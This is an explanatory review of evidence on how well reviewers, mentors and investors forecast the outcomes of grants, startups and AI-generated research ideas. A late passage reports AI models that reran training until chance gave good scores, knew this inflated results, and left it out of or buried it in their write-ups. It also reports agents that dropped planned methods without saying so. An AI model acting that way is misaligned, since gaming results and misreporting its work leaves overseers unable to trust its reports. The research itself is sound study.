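If reviewers can tell better proposals from worse across the whole scale, outcomes should improve with scores throughout. If they can only reject weak proposals, outcomes should improve steeply with scores among the weak ones and hardly at all among the good ones. Funded grants come almost entirely from the good end of the scale, so their outcomes can fit either pattern. The range correction can't show which pattern is right, because it assumes a straight-line relationship. If the relationship is steeper among weak proposals, even the corrected correlation understates how well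 reviewers can sort the full set of proposals.

Rates of agreement between reviewers can also mislead. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top ones. This is not good evidence that reviewers are better at recognising weak proposals, because fundable scores ran only from 1.0 to 1.9, while unfundable ones ran from 2.0 to 5.0. Two reviewers could differ widely about a poor application and still agree that it was unfundable. The gaps between their scores were larger for the poorer applications.

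The corrections show that a correlation of 0.1 among funded grants is compatible with useful judgment across all applicants. But they don't justify choosing between two strong proposals because their scores differ by a few points, since panels as they now work have very little basis for telling such proposals apart.

More reviewers might improve those choices, and low agreement between reviewers suggests more room for improvement. Fang and colleagues' correlation of 0.09 already includes the effect of reviewers' errors. If the panels' scores for strong proposals have a reliability of 0.2, the attenuation formula implies that the highest correlation any number of similar reviewers could achieve is about 0.2. If the reliability is only 0.02, the maximum is about 0.6, because random error would be hiding nearly all of the reviewers' ability to predict outcomes. But if three reviewers have a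 reliability of 0.02, it would take nearly 150 to reach a reliability of 0.5.

Lindner and Nakamura describe a study that would answer more of this question. A funder would pick projects at random from the whole range of scores, have the applicants carry them out without changes prompted by the review, and judge the results by a better measure than citations. About 200 projects would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2, but it would take many more to tell whether the relationship is linear. At the NIH heart institute's median of $1.87 million for a regular grant, 200 projects would cost about $370 million. NIH spends around $50 billion a year on health research, according to *Why do reviewers disagree?*, so the study would cost less than 1% of that.

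## Why judges foresee some ventures better than others

Researchers can follow startups across the whole range of scores more cheaply than other projects, but the results vary a lot. Mentors at MIT had some success in predicting which hardware and medical ventures would reach the market, but not which apps would. Trained judges in Nigeria could predict almost nothing about how ventures would turn out. How well judges predict outcomes may therefore depend on the kind of project.

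### What mentors at MIT could foresee

MIT's Venture Mentoring Service gives free advice to people connected with the university who want to start a company. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) follows 652 ventures that joined the service between 2005 and 2012. The final version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and reaches the same conclusion about which sectors the mentors could judge.

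A staff member talked to each founder and wrote a short summary of the idea, the likely customers, the help the venture needed and the founders themselves. The same person wrote nearly all the summaries, so a founder's own writing style couldn't sway the mentors who read them. Each summary went to about 144 mentors, most of whom had started companies or run new businesses inside large ones. Mentors who wanted to work with a venture replied separately, without having met its founders. They volunteered for fewer than 5% of the ventures they read about. The researchers used the share of mentors who volunteered as the venture's rating.

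The service kept the ratings from the founders, and a high rating brought a venture little extra help that could have made the prediction come true. Ventures normally started with two to four mentors however many volunteered, and staff chose among them partly by availability. The service also didn't accept active professional investors as mentors.

Popular ventures still had somewhat more contact with mentors, so Scott and colleagues checked whether the extra help explained the link between ratings and success. They recalculated each venture's rating using only mentors who had volunteered but never met the venture, and the link hardly changed. It was also about as strong among the 259 ventures that had met mentors at most twice.

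A venture counted as a success if it had reached the market by summer 2014, meaning it had recurring revenue from the product or service it was set up to sell. One-off consulting fees didn't count. By this standard, 22.4% succeeded. When the researchers controlled only for when the venture joined, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a chance of success 5.4 percentage points higher. The difference fell to 3.8 points when they also controlled for sector, patents, links to academic research, legal status, the founder's background and contact with mentors. These differences correspond to correlations of roughly 0.13 and 0.09, so the mentors did about as well as NIH's panels.

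Ventures in the bottom three-fifths of the ratings did about equally well, and success rose only in the top two-fifths. If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank good ones, the opposite should happen. However, mentors could only volunteer or stay silent, so someone who thought an idea was hopeless gave the same response as someone who found it mildly dull. The ratings were therefore bound to be poor at separating bad ideas from mediocre ones.

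### Hardware and apps

The table shows how much the probability of success rose when the share of volunteers was one standard deviation (2.68 percentage points) higher. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Ventures | Rise in chance of success (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices | 5.6 | 2.7 |
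| All other sectors, mainly apps, websites, business software and consumer products | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| *Within hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices:* | | |
| Grew out of academic research | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Did not | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Had filed for a patent or similar protection | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Had not | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Already a legal company | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Not yet a legal company | 9.1 | 3.0 |

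Scott and colleagues think the difference between sectors arises because some ventures change more than others after the mentors read about them. The founders of an app can try a new idea every few weeks at little cost, so the mentors may have judged a plan that nobody carried out, whereas a company built around a patented sensor can't easily change its business. The mentors did best on ventures with academic research or patents, which fits this explanation because those ventures' original ideas were the hardest to abandon.

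But the evidence for a difference between sectors is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. The mentors' ratings were a statistically significant predictor in one group and not in the other, but that doesn't show that the groups differ. The gap between the sectors is 3.2 points, and its standard error would be about 3.6 if the two estimates were independent, so chance could easily have produced it. The gap between ventures with and without academic research is larger, at about 8 points, but its standard error is about 5.

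The mentors' own careers might also matter. Only 7% had worked mainly on consumer websites and apps, which made up 28% of the ventures, while 46% had worked mainly in hardware or life sciences. Scott and colleagues doubt that industry knowledge explains much. Among the hardware, energy and life sciences ventures, interest from mentors outside the industry predicted success, but interest from insiders didn't. However, outsiders outnumbered insiders nearly four to one, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers regrouped the mentors into two groups of similar size. They ran this test only in the sectors where mentors had judged well, so we can't tell from it whether people who had built apps would have been better at judging app ventures.

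Other studies give the sector explanation mixed support. The Canadian analysts could tell better inventions from worse ones, at least in the earlier sample, which fits the explanation because an invention is hard to swap for another. But Howell found that officials' rankings of energy startups did not predict later success, even though energy is one of the sectors where the MIT mentors supposedly had foresight.

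### Business plans in Nigeria

If short summaries leave out what judges need, longer plans should help. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone studied YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition that gave 1,200 winners almost $50,000 each. The plans averaged 13,000 words and came with spreadsheets of financial projections. The organisers removed the applicants' names and trained 20 judges who knew business and local conditions. Judges typically spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan and scored it out of 100 across ten criteria.

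Three years later, surveyors asked whether each business was operating and recorded its employees, sales and profits. The grants had helped the winners, so McKenzie and Sansone analysed winners and losers separately, with more than 1,050 businesses in each group.

Losers with higher scores did slightly worse on all four measures, though chance could explain the differences. Winners with higher scores had more employees, but they had also received bigger grants. Once the researchers controlled for grant size, the link between score and number of employees was no longer statistically significant.

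Range restriction is a weak explanation for the judges' failure to predict results here, because the losers' scores ran from 2 to 73 and their results varied enormously. The judges also showed no sign of being better at spotting weak plans, since results didn't rise with scores even among the lowest-scored plans. However, the competition's first round had already removed about three-quarters of applicants, who may have included most of the hopeless ones.

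Unreliable marking is a more plausible explanation for the lack of a detectable correlation between scores and success, but probably not a sufficient one. An independent team marked 204 of the plans again, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original average. Neither team was much harsher overall, but they could still have disagreed about every plan. Suppose each score came from one judge with a reliability of 0.2. If perfectly reliable scores would have had a correlation of 0.2 with success, the actual correlation would be about 0.09. With more than 1,000 businesses, the researchers would probably have detected even that.

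The judges' marks for "ability to manage" predicted all four outcomes among the losers, even after a correction for the number of tests, but none among the winners. The competition added these marks to nine others that mostly predicted nothing, which hid the useful information about the losers.

### Could a computer do better?

McKenzie and Sansone also tried to predict the results with statistical models. Some used a few facts that economists expected to matter, such as the owner's age, gender and score on a reasoning test. Others used machine learning to search 566 possible predictors. The researchers fitted every model on 80% of the businesses and tested it on the rest.

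| Method | Correct predictions of whether a losing applicant's business was operating |
|---|---|
| Predicting that every business would be operating | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | No better than 58.8% |
| Reasoning test alone | 67.1% |
| Best of the economists' models | 67.1% |
| Machine learning, three methods | 60.2% to 66.2% |

A 12-question puzzle test predicted outcomes better than a judge reading 13,000 words. Surveyors gave the test after the competition, so the researchers assumed that people's reasoning ability hadn't changed much since they applied. No method predicted well, though, and the models accounted for at most 13% of the variation in profits and sales among losers and less than 4% among winners.

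The judges also struggled to find the exceptional businesses. Their highest scores went to 13% to 16% of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10% expected from guessing. The models typically found about 20%. Each of these tests had only about 21 top businesses, so the models found roughly one more than the judges did.

None of these models used the text of the business plans, because the researchers didn't have it. A language model could process all of the plans and might detect things that a tired judge misses. Testing this on old competitions could mislead, because the model's training data may include which companies succeeded, so a fair test needs ventures whose results aren't known yet.

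*Enhancing Selection of Climate Tech Startups with AI* (2025) describes a competition that combined human and AI evaluations of climate startups, aiming to make selection faster and more accurate. Contests like this could fairly test whether AI improves prediction if the organisers recorded the human and AI scores separately before choosing winners, and then followed the losers as well as the winners. A combined score can't show whether the AI or the people improved the prediction. Given the evidence from Nigeria, a model should also have to beat an inexpensive alternative, such as a reasoning test, as well as the judges.

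### Judges who met the founders

Judges in Ghana predicted outcomes better than those in Nigeria, but they had more than a written plan to judge from. For *Identifying Gazelles* (2016), Fafchamps and Woodruff ran a competition for small firms that had two to 20 employees and had been in business for nine years on average. Three or four judges read each owner's plan of six to eight pages. They then watched a 15-minute presentation, asked questions for another 15 minutes, and rated the firm's potential for growth.

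The researchers surveyed the firms about one and two years later and combined employees, sales, profits and investment into one measure of growth. Firms that the panel rated one standard deviation higher grew 0.16 standard deviations more on average. A survey of the owner's ability, access to credit and management practices predicted growth slightly better and cost much less. But adding the panel's rating to the survey increased the share of variation explained by 1.6 percentage points, so the judges had some useful information that wasn't in the survey.

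That estimate is rough because it is based on only about 140 firms. According to Scott and colleagues, the judges also told the owners what they thought, which could have affected how the firms did. The ratings depended heavily on the meeting or on facts about an existing business. The judges' marks for the written plan correlated at only 0.47 with their final rating of growth potential, so the study is weak evidence that anyone can predict growth from a plan alone.

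Professional investors usually know even more before they decide. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, obtained records from a successful venture capital firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners had scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual return, as a multiple of the money invested, was 0.1. The scores of companies that did extremely well were statistically indistinguishable from those of companies that failed.

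This result covers only companies the partners chose to back. If they funded the top-scoring 2% of the companies they considered, the usual correction for range restriction would raise the correlation to about 0.29. This estimate is very rough because venture returns are too uneven to meet the formula's assumptions. Similarly, in MIT's data, the mentors' ratings predicted success across all ventures but not among those that had raised money from professional investors.

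### When judges disagree

All these studies combine several opinions into one score, which may lose useful information. In *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, Gius (2024) examined 2,650 startups in 67 competitions, some of which Howell had also studied. At least three judges separately scored each startup from 1 to 7. Gius measured disagreement as the standard deviation of their scores, then looked up the startups' later funding, revenue and exits (sales of the company or stock market listings).

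Among startups with the same average score, those that divided the judges did better on all three measures and were no more likely to fail. This counts against the explanation that judges disagree about risky companies, which produce more extreme results in both directions.

Gius's explanation is that a startup can't make much money from an idea everyone likes, because competitors will copy it. His main example is Airbnb. The investor Fred Wilson turned it down because he couldn't see air mattresses in living rooms competing with hotels, while Paul Graham, who founded the startup programme Y Combinator, was enthusiastic. Established hotel companies presumably shared Wilson's doubts and left Airbnb alone. In support of this explanation, Gius found that judges disagreed more about startups with unusual descriptions, and that disagreement predicted success only for those startups. Judges disagreed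 most about business models and were more likely to agree about the quality of the team.

Competitions shouldn't use this result to pick the startups that judges disagree about most. Some disagreement comes from careless or uninformed scoring, and with three to five judges it's hard to tell that apart from a real difference of opinion. Gius could also match only 1,060 of the startups to Crunchbase, a database of companies and investments, and 742 to PitchBook, a similar database. Startups that never attracted attention are probably less likely to appear in either.

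The result also may not apply to other kinds of proposal. Wang found that choosing rejected machine-learning papers because one reviewer loved them worked about as well as a lottery. That makes sense if Gius is right about copying, since a paper doesn't become less useful when every reviewer can see that it's good.

### Which explanations hold up

Among MIT's hardware, energy and life sciences ventures, the interest of mentors without doctorates predicted success, while the interest of mentors with a PhD or medical degree didn't. Mentors with those degrees should have been the best judges of technical feasibility, so it is hard to explain the results by saying that a document can show whether a device will work but not whether anyone will buy it. That explanation also fits poorly with the summaries the mentors read, because the staff who wrote them presented every venture positively and rarely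 questioned whether its technology would work.

Perhaps demand was easier to foresee for those ventures. One of the sample summaries describes software that measures a medical condition objectively, which would let hospitals diagnose it more cheaply. A mentor without medical training can see why a hospital might pay for that. Another describes a personalised content service with an "addicting social network", whose success is harder to predict because it depends on whether users' friends join too. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the mentors' results better than the idea that they were good at judging technology.

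Slow feedback is another possible explanation. Fafchamps and Woodruff cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that experts forecast well when outcomes are reasonably predictable, they have a lot of practice, and they quickly learn whether they were right. People who judge startups may wait years to find out, and they may never hear what happened to the ones they rejected.

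Poor feedback could explain why judges are bad forecasters in general, but it can't explain why the MIT mentors did worse on apps than on life sciences. Web companies tend to fail sooner than life sciences companies, so judges should learn faster about apps. Better feedback also has limited value if the outcome is hard to predict. The Nigerian models were trained on the results of about 800 businesses, which is more feedback than most judges will ever get, and their predictions were still poor.

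Investors' track records offer little evidence that they learn to pick winners. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) found that each additional stock market listing among a venture capital firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate up to 8% higher on its later ones. That advantage faded with time, though it should have lasted if investors were steadily learning. Nanda and colleagues attribute much of the success to investing in the right places at the right times.

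The number of judges probably matters. If MIT's mentors had volunteered at random, the share volunteering for each venture would have had a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 2.7, which implies that the mentors' combined ratings had a reliability of roughly 0.6. Averaging six reviewers' ratings would give the same reliability if each reviewer had a reliability of 0.2. Howell's officials had three outside reviews per proposal, so some of MIT's advantage may come from having more opinions to average. The number of judges can't explain the difference between hardware and apps, because the same mentors judged both.

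A few extreme successes also make investors look worse at forecasting than they are. Kerr and colleagues examined American startups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned. As with Proposal F, missing one extreme success could hide an investor's skill at ranking the rest. But this doesn't explain why the judges in Nigeria couldn't even predict which businesses would still be operating, since survival is a yes-or-no outcome that a few extreme successes can't distort.

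Investors can tolerate poor foresight if they can pay a little to learn more before committing the rest of their money. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so it isn't worth funding. But suppose a small experiment has a 10% chance of going well, and a good result would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project's expected value would then be $1,000, or $890 after its cost. Since the experiment goes well only one time in ten, it is worth running if it costs less than $89.

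## Whether reviewers judge the research plan or the way it reads

MIT's mentors predicted outcomes better from short summaries than the Nigerian judges did from 13,000-word plans, perhaps because reviewers make little use of the detail in a long proposal. They may rely on the applicant's record, or on how exciting the project sounds. Relying on how exciting it sounds would matter more now that a language model can make almost any project sound exciting.

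### Scoring applications without the full proposal

The Dutch Research Council, the main public funder of science in the Netherlands, tested what happens when reviewers don't see the full proposal. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) analyses the results. The experiment covered the first round of a 2018 competition in the social sciences and humanities, in which 182 researchers applied for awards of €800,000. Regular panelists scored the applications as usual. The council also recruited 41 "shadow" panelists, whose scores didn't count. About half of them, chosen at random, received each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others received the CV and a one-paragraph summary.

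Simsek and colleagues took pairs of applications that a shadow panelist had scored and checked whether a regular panelist put them in the same order. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. Shadow panelists with the full proposal agreed 58.9% of the time, and those with only the summary agreed 55.2% of the time. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.43).

Simsek and colleagues conclude that funders could make similar preselections from CVs and summaries alone, but their experiment was too small to support that. If the full text accounted for all the agreement beyond chance, withholding it would have cut agreement by 8.9 percentage points, from 58.9% to 50%. The p-value implies a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the experiment had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting even that effect.

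When both panelists had read the full proposals, they agreed less about the proposed research than about the CVs. Their research scores put two applications in the same order only 53.4% of the time, compared with 59.7% for their CV scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the correlation between two panelists' scores was about 0.11 for the research and 0.30 for the CV.

Reading the text may have changed the panelists' scores a lot but in different directions, so low agreement doesn't mean that they ignored it. Some of them may also have noticed things that do predict success, as the specialist reviewers in Denmark seem to have done, and a measure of agreement wouldn't show that. The experiment didn't track the projects' outcomes, so it can't show whether panelists with the full text made better choices.

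A plan written by an AI system comes without a CV. Unless reviewers know how the same model's earlier plans turned out, they have to rely on the plan itself, which is the part of an application that these panelists agreed about least.

### AI-written ideas that impressed reviewers

Two linked experiments at Stanford show how experts respond to research plans written by AI. In the first, Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers to write one idea each about prompting, or wording a language model's instructions so that it performs better (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024). The researchers chose among seven topics, including bias, coding and factual accuracy, and had ten days. An AI agent supplied a matching idea for each topic they chose. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to generate 4,000 short ideas per topic. Only about 200 of these were distinct, and the agent ranked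 them by comparing them in pairs.

The human writers and the AI agent filled in the same template, with a problem, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. Si and colleagues then had a language model rewrite every idea in the same style to stop reviewers from reacting to the prose. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time. The AI ideas were still longer, averaging 1,186 words to the human ideas' 902, so they may have looked more thorough.

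Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.62 for novelty and the human ideas 4.86 (p = 0.03). The overall scores were nearly the same, at 4.83 and 4.69.

The reviewers were comparing experts' ordinary ideas with the ones the AI agent ranked highest out of about 200. Of the 49 expert writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their ideas at about the top 43% of those they had worked on before.

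The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Feasibility scores varied at least as much as novelty scores, so the reviewers saw differences in feasibility but gave them almost no weight in their overall scores.

The reviewers also agreed very little with one another. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters. The other group agreed with that sorting 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at ICLR, a leading AI conference, agreed 71.9% of the time.

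### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

For the second experiment, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn these ideas into finished projects. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or the agent had written it. The agent had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each produced a four-page paper with code. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

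This study avoids several problems with the grant studies. Nobody picked the projects by their review scores, so range restriction is much less of a concern, and the outcome is an expert judgment of the finished work instead of a citation count. It resembles the study that Lindner and Nakamura wanted a funder to run, but it has only 43 projects, and theirs would need about 200.

The table gives average scores from 1 to 10 before and after execution, and the correlation between the two sets of scores within each group.

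| Score | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 |

Before execution, the effectiveness score was a forecast of how well the method would work, and afterwards it was a rating of the results. On the second study's scale, a 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods in some settings, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means the method was mostly no better than existing ones. So reviewers expected the AI ideas to bring noticeable improvements, but the results were somewhere between mixed and little or no gain.

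After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse is weaker. If every review is treated as independent, the human ideas scored significantly higher on effectiveness, excitement and overall quality. But each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project aren't independent. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea, none of the differences after execution was significant.

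The correlations are weak, and the largest is negative, meaning that the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to produce less exciting papers. With so few projects, any of these correlations could easily be off by 0.4, so they are consistent both with reviewers having no foresight and with a true correlation of about 0.2, the corrected estimate for NIH panels.

Reviewers' average forecast of effectiveness was almost exactly right for human ideas, although they showed little sign of knowing which ideas would work. For AI ideas, their average forecast was nearly two points too high. This suggests that AI authorship mainly harms reviewers' calibration, since they had little ability to rank ideas in the first place. That would be a problem for plan approval, which depends more on calibration than on ranking.

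### Why the AI ideas fell further

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rarely discussed the design of the experiments. One wrote that an AI idea would be publishable if the experiments showed significant improvements. After execution, nearly all reviewers discussed the results, and many raised problems that earlier reviewers had overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods (baselines), heavy computing requirements and doubtful measures of success.

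NIH tells its reviewers to assume a project will succeed when they judge its importance. This is reasonable, but it favours some ideas over others because it gives no credit for being likely to work. Reviewers in the first study described human ideas as less original and more grounded in methods already known to work. One said of a human idea that it wasn't groundbreaking "but it will probably work".

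Some reviewers of the ideas evidently saw these problems in the text, because the first study lists missing baselines, badly chosen datasets and excessive cost among the common complaints about AI ideas. But either too few reviewers noticed them, or those who noticed didn't lower their scores enough.

Some of the weaknesses were easy to check. One AI plan called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Six AI plans, and none of the human ones, called for people to judge the model's answers, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Reviewers of one of these six proposals had been excited by its planned analysis with native speakers, and reviewers of the finished paper criticised it for leaving that analysis out. But these substitutions explain little of the overall result, because the AI ideas' scores fell just as far when Si and colleagues excluded all six.

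Regression to the mean could explain more. When scores are noisy, ideas with unusually high scores have usually had some luck with their reviewers, and a second set of reviewers will tend to score them lower even if nothing else changes. The AI ideas in the second study averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for the full set of 49 in the first study. The human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for their full set. If those differences were entirely luck, new reviewers would have narrowed the gap between the two groups by about 0.8 points before anyone ran an experiment.

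The AI ideas lost 1.83 points more on effectiveness than the human ideas, and regression to the mean could account for up to about 40% of that difference. The remaining point or so is close to what chance could produce in a sample of this size. By the same calculation, regression to the mean could account for a third to a half of the difference in excitement and overall score, but only a tenth of the difference in novelty, so luck with reviewers can't fully explain the results. Si and colleagues could have measured the effect of that luck by having the same 43 ideas reviewed again before anyone carried them out.

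Reviewers may also have stricter standards for papers than for ideas. That probably explains why the overall score of the human ideas fell by 0.6 points while their other scores hardly changed. It is a poor explanation for the difference between the two groups, because the same reviewers judged both without knowing which was which.

The AI ideas also do not seem to have gone to worse researchers. Their researchers spent an average of 94 hours on the work, compared with 113 for the human ideas, but were slightly more familiar with their topics. Reviewers rated the code equally good and found that the papers followed the original ideas about equally closely.

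The way the agent chose its ideas may also have contributed. It submitted the ideas that a language model ranked highest after comparing them, and Si and colleagues had picked that ranking method because it was good at distinguishing accepted conference papers from rejected ones. The more ideas an agent can generate and discard, the better the ones it keeps will look to a reviewer, whether or not they work. Someone approving an AI system's plan may not know how many other plans the system considered or how it chose this one.

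### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and newer models' plans may disappoint reviewers less. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine more recent models. They gave each model the titles and abstracts of earlier work related to a paper and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then classified every idea, including its own, by the gap addressed and the kind of method used.

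The models' ideas were much more alike than the human ones. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas involved connecting separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the ideas from two of the models and in 2% of the human ones. People more often proposed replacing one part of an existing method. Letting two models reason at length before answering further increased the share of their ideas that connected separate lines of research.

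This measures the kind of idea, not its quality. The comparison also favours the human ideas, since they came from finished papers, whose authors already knew what had worked. But it suggests one reason why AI ideas might seem novel to reviewers. Combining two methods for the first time is new, even if nobody has done it before because there is no benefit. A reviewer who has read only one such plan may find it original because they haven't seen enough of them to recognise the pattern.

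Later studies have had AI agents do the research themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model for each question. The researchers who had written those papers graded the agent's results as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

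The agents went wrong in carrying out their plans, not in their early ideas. The original authors said that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, and the literature reviews impressed them. They might well have approved a plan on the first day. But one agent, which had planned to explore for 42 hours and test three methods, settled on one method after five hours and ignored the other two. Both agents also dropped promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. A reader of the plan could hardly have foreseen that, because the agents didn't do what they had planned.

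The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts found later. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the research. Similarly, when a user sends a plan back with comments, the next version may address every comment and still describe the same bad project.

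Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators, who knew the set-up but not the research questions, to predict how it would go. These AI researchers had a reasonable idea of whether the agents would succeed, but were wrong about what the agents would find hard. They gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem themselves.

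Two projects is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to other answers. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

A test with a numerical result depends less on the graders' taste. Owen and Bye (2026) ran such a test for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, they describe asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models. They compared the results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

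The models' own accounts made their work look better than it was. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both described their methods in detail, even though the methods had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research.

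These were reports of finished work, but an agent's plan can also report work already done. The agent may write that it explored the code and found the cause of a problem, or that a quick test gave good results. That evidence should make a plan easier to judge than an untested idea, but only if the reviewer can check it without relying on the agent's summary.

Models have improved since. Epoch AI also tests them on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks also include graphic design, so an average score doesn't show how good the research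 plans were. None of these later studies repeats the Stanford comparison of experts' scores before and after execution, so it's unclear whether reviewers are better or worse calibrated about newer models' plans.

### Does good writing still signal a good project?

Before language models, reviewers who favored enthusiastic proposals may have been responding in part to real evidence of a project's promise. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024) reports that proposals with a larger share of promotional words were up to twice as likely to win funding. Promotional wording was also associated with more innovative projects, and among funded grants, those with more promotional proposals tended to produce papers with more citations.

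Promotional words can't make an experiment work, so they must have predicted success for some other reason. Perhaps researchers with original ideas described them more confidently, or perhaps people who are good at promoting a proposal are also good at promoting the resulting papers. In the second case, the words would predict citations even if the research were no better.

Either link could weaken once applicants use AI to write. Persuasive writing helps reviewers identify strong proposals only if it is more common in strong proposals than in weak ones. Suppose that half of all proposals are strong, and that 60% of strong proposals and 30% of weak ones are persuasively written. A persuasive proposal then has a 67% chance of being strong. If applicants' use of a language model raises both shares to 90%, the chance falls to 50%, the same as for proposals overall. Reviewers who still treated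 persuasive writing as a sign of strength would then be too optimistic about 90% of proposals.

AI help could also make review fairer. Some researchers with good projects write badly or are writing in their second or third language, and a model could remove that disadvantage. Reviewers would then have to pay more attention to the plan itself, which would be an improvement if they can judge it. The low agreement in the Dutch and Stanford experiments is a reason to doubt that they can.

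The Stanford experiments can't show how much reviewers relied on style, because Si and colleagues removed the differences in style before anyone read the ideas. A funder could test this by having a language model rewrite a random half of its applications, without changing the plans, before sending them all to reviewers. If the rewritten applications scored higher, reviewers would be rewarding the prose. If scores for the original applications predicted results better than scores for the rewritten ones, reviewers would have learned something useful from the applicants' own writing that AI editing removed.

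## Whether language models forecast experiments better than people

When reviewers fail to predict how a project turns out, either the proposal lacked the information they needed or they didn't use it. Giving the same text to a language model helps to tell which. If the model predicts much better, the reviewers missed something. If both do badly, the proposal may not contain the needed information.

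The comparison is imperfect because a model also uses what it learned in training. It may predict better than people because its training data included more information about similar projects, not because it makes better use of the proposal.

### Choosing the better of two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test from AI conference papers. Each question described two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a language model into ignoring its safety rules. The forecaster had to say which idea had done better on more benchmarks (standard tests). Both ideas in each question came from the same paper, so that differences between papers' methods wouldn't affect the result. A language model wrote the descriptions, leaving out the results, and 16 students checked them against the papers.

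The finished test had 1,585 pairs. At least one idea in each pair came out after June 1, 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs with the answers included. They also gave it a search agent that found and summarised related papers from before that date. This system picked the better idea 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 with the search agent but no fine-tuning.

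Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, took part in the human comparison. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%).

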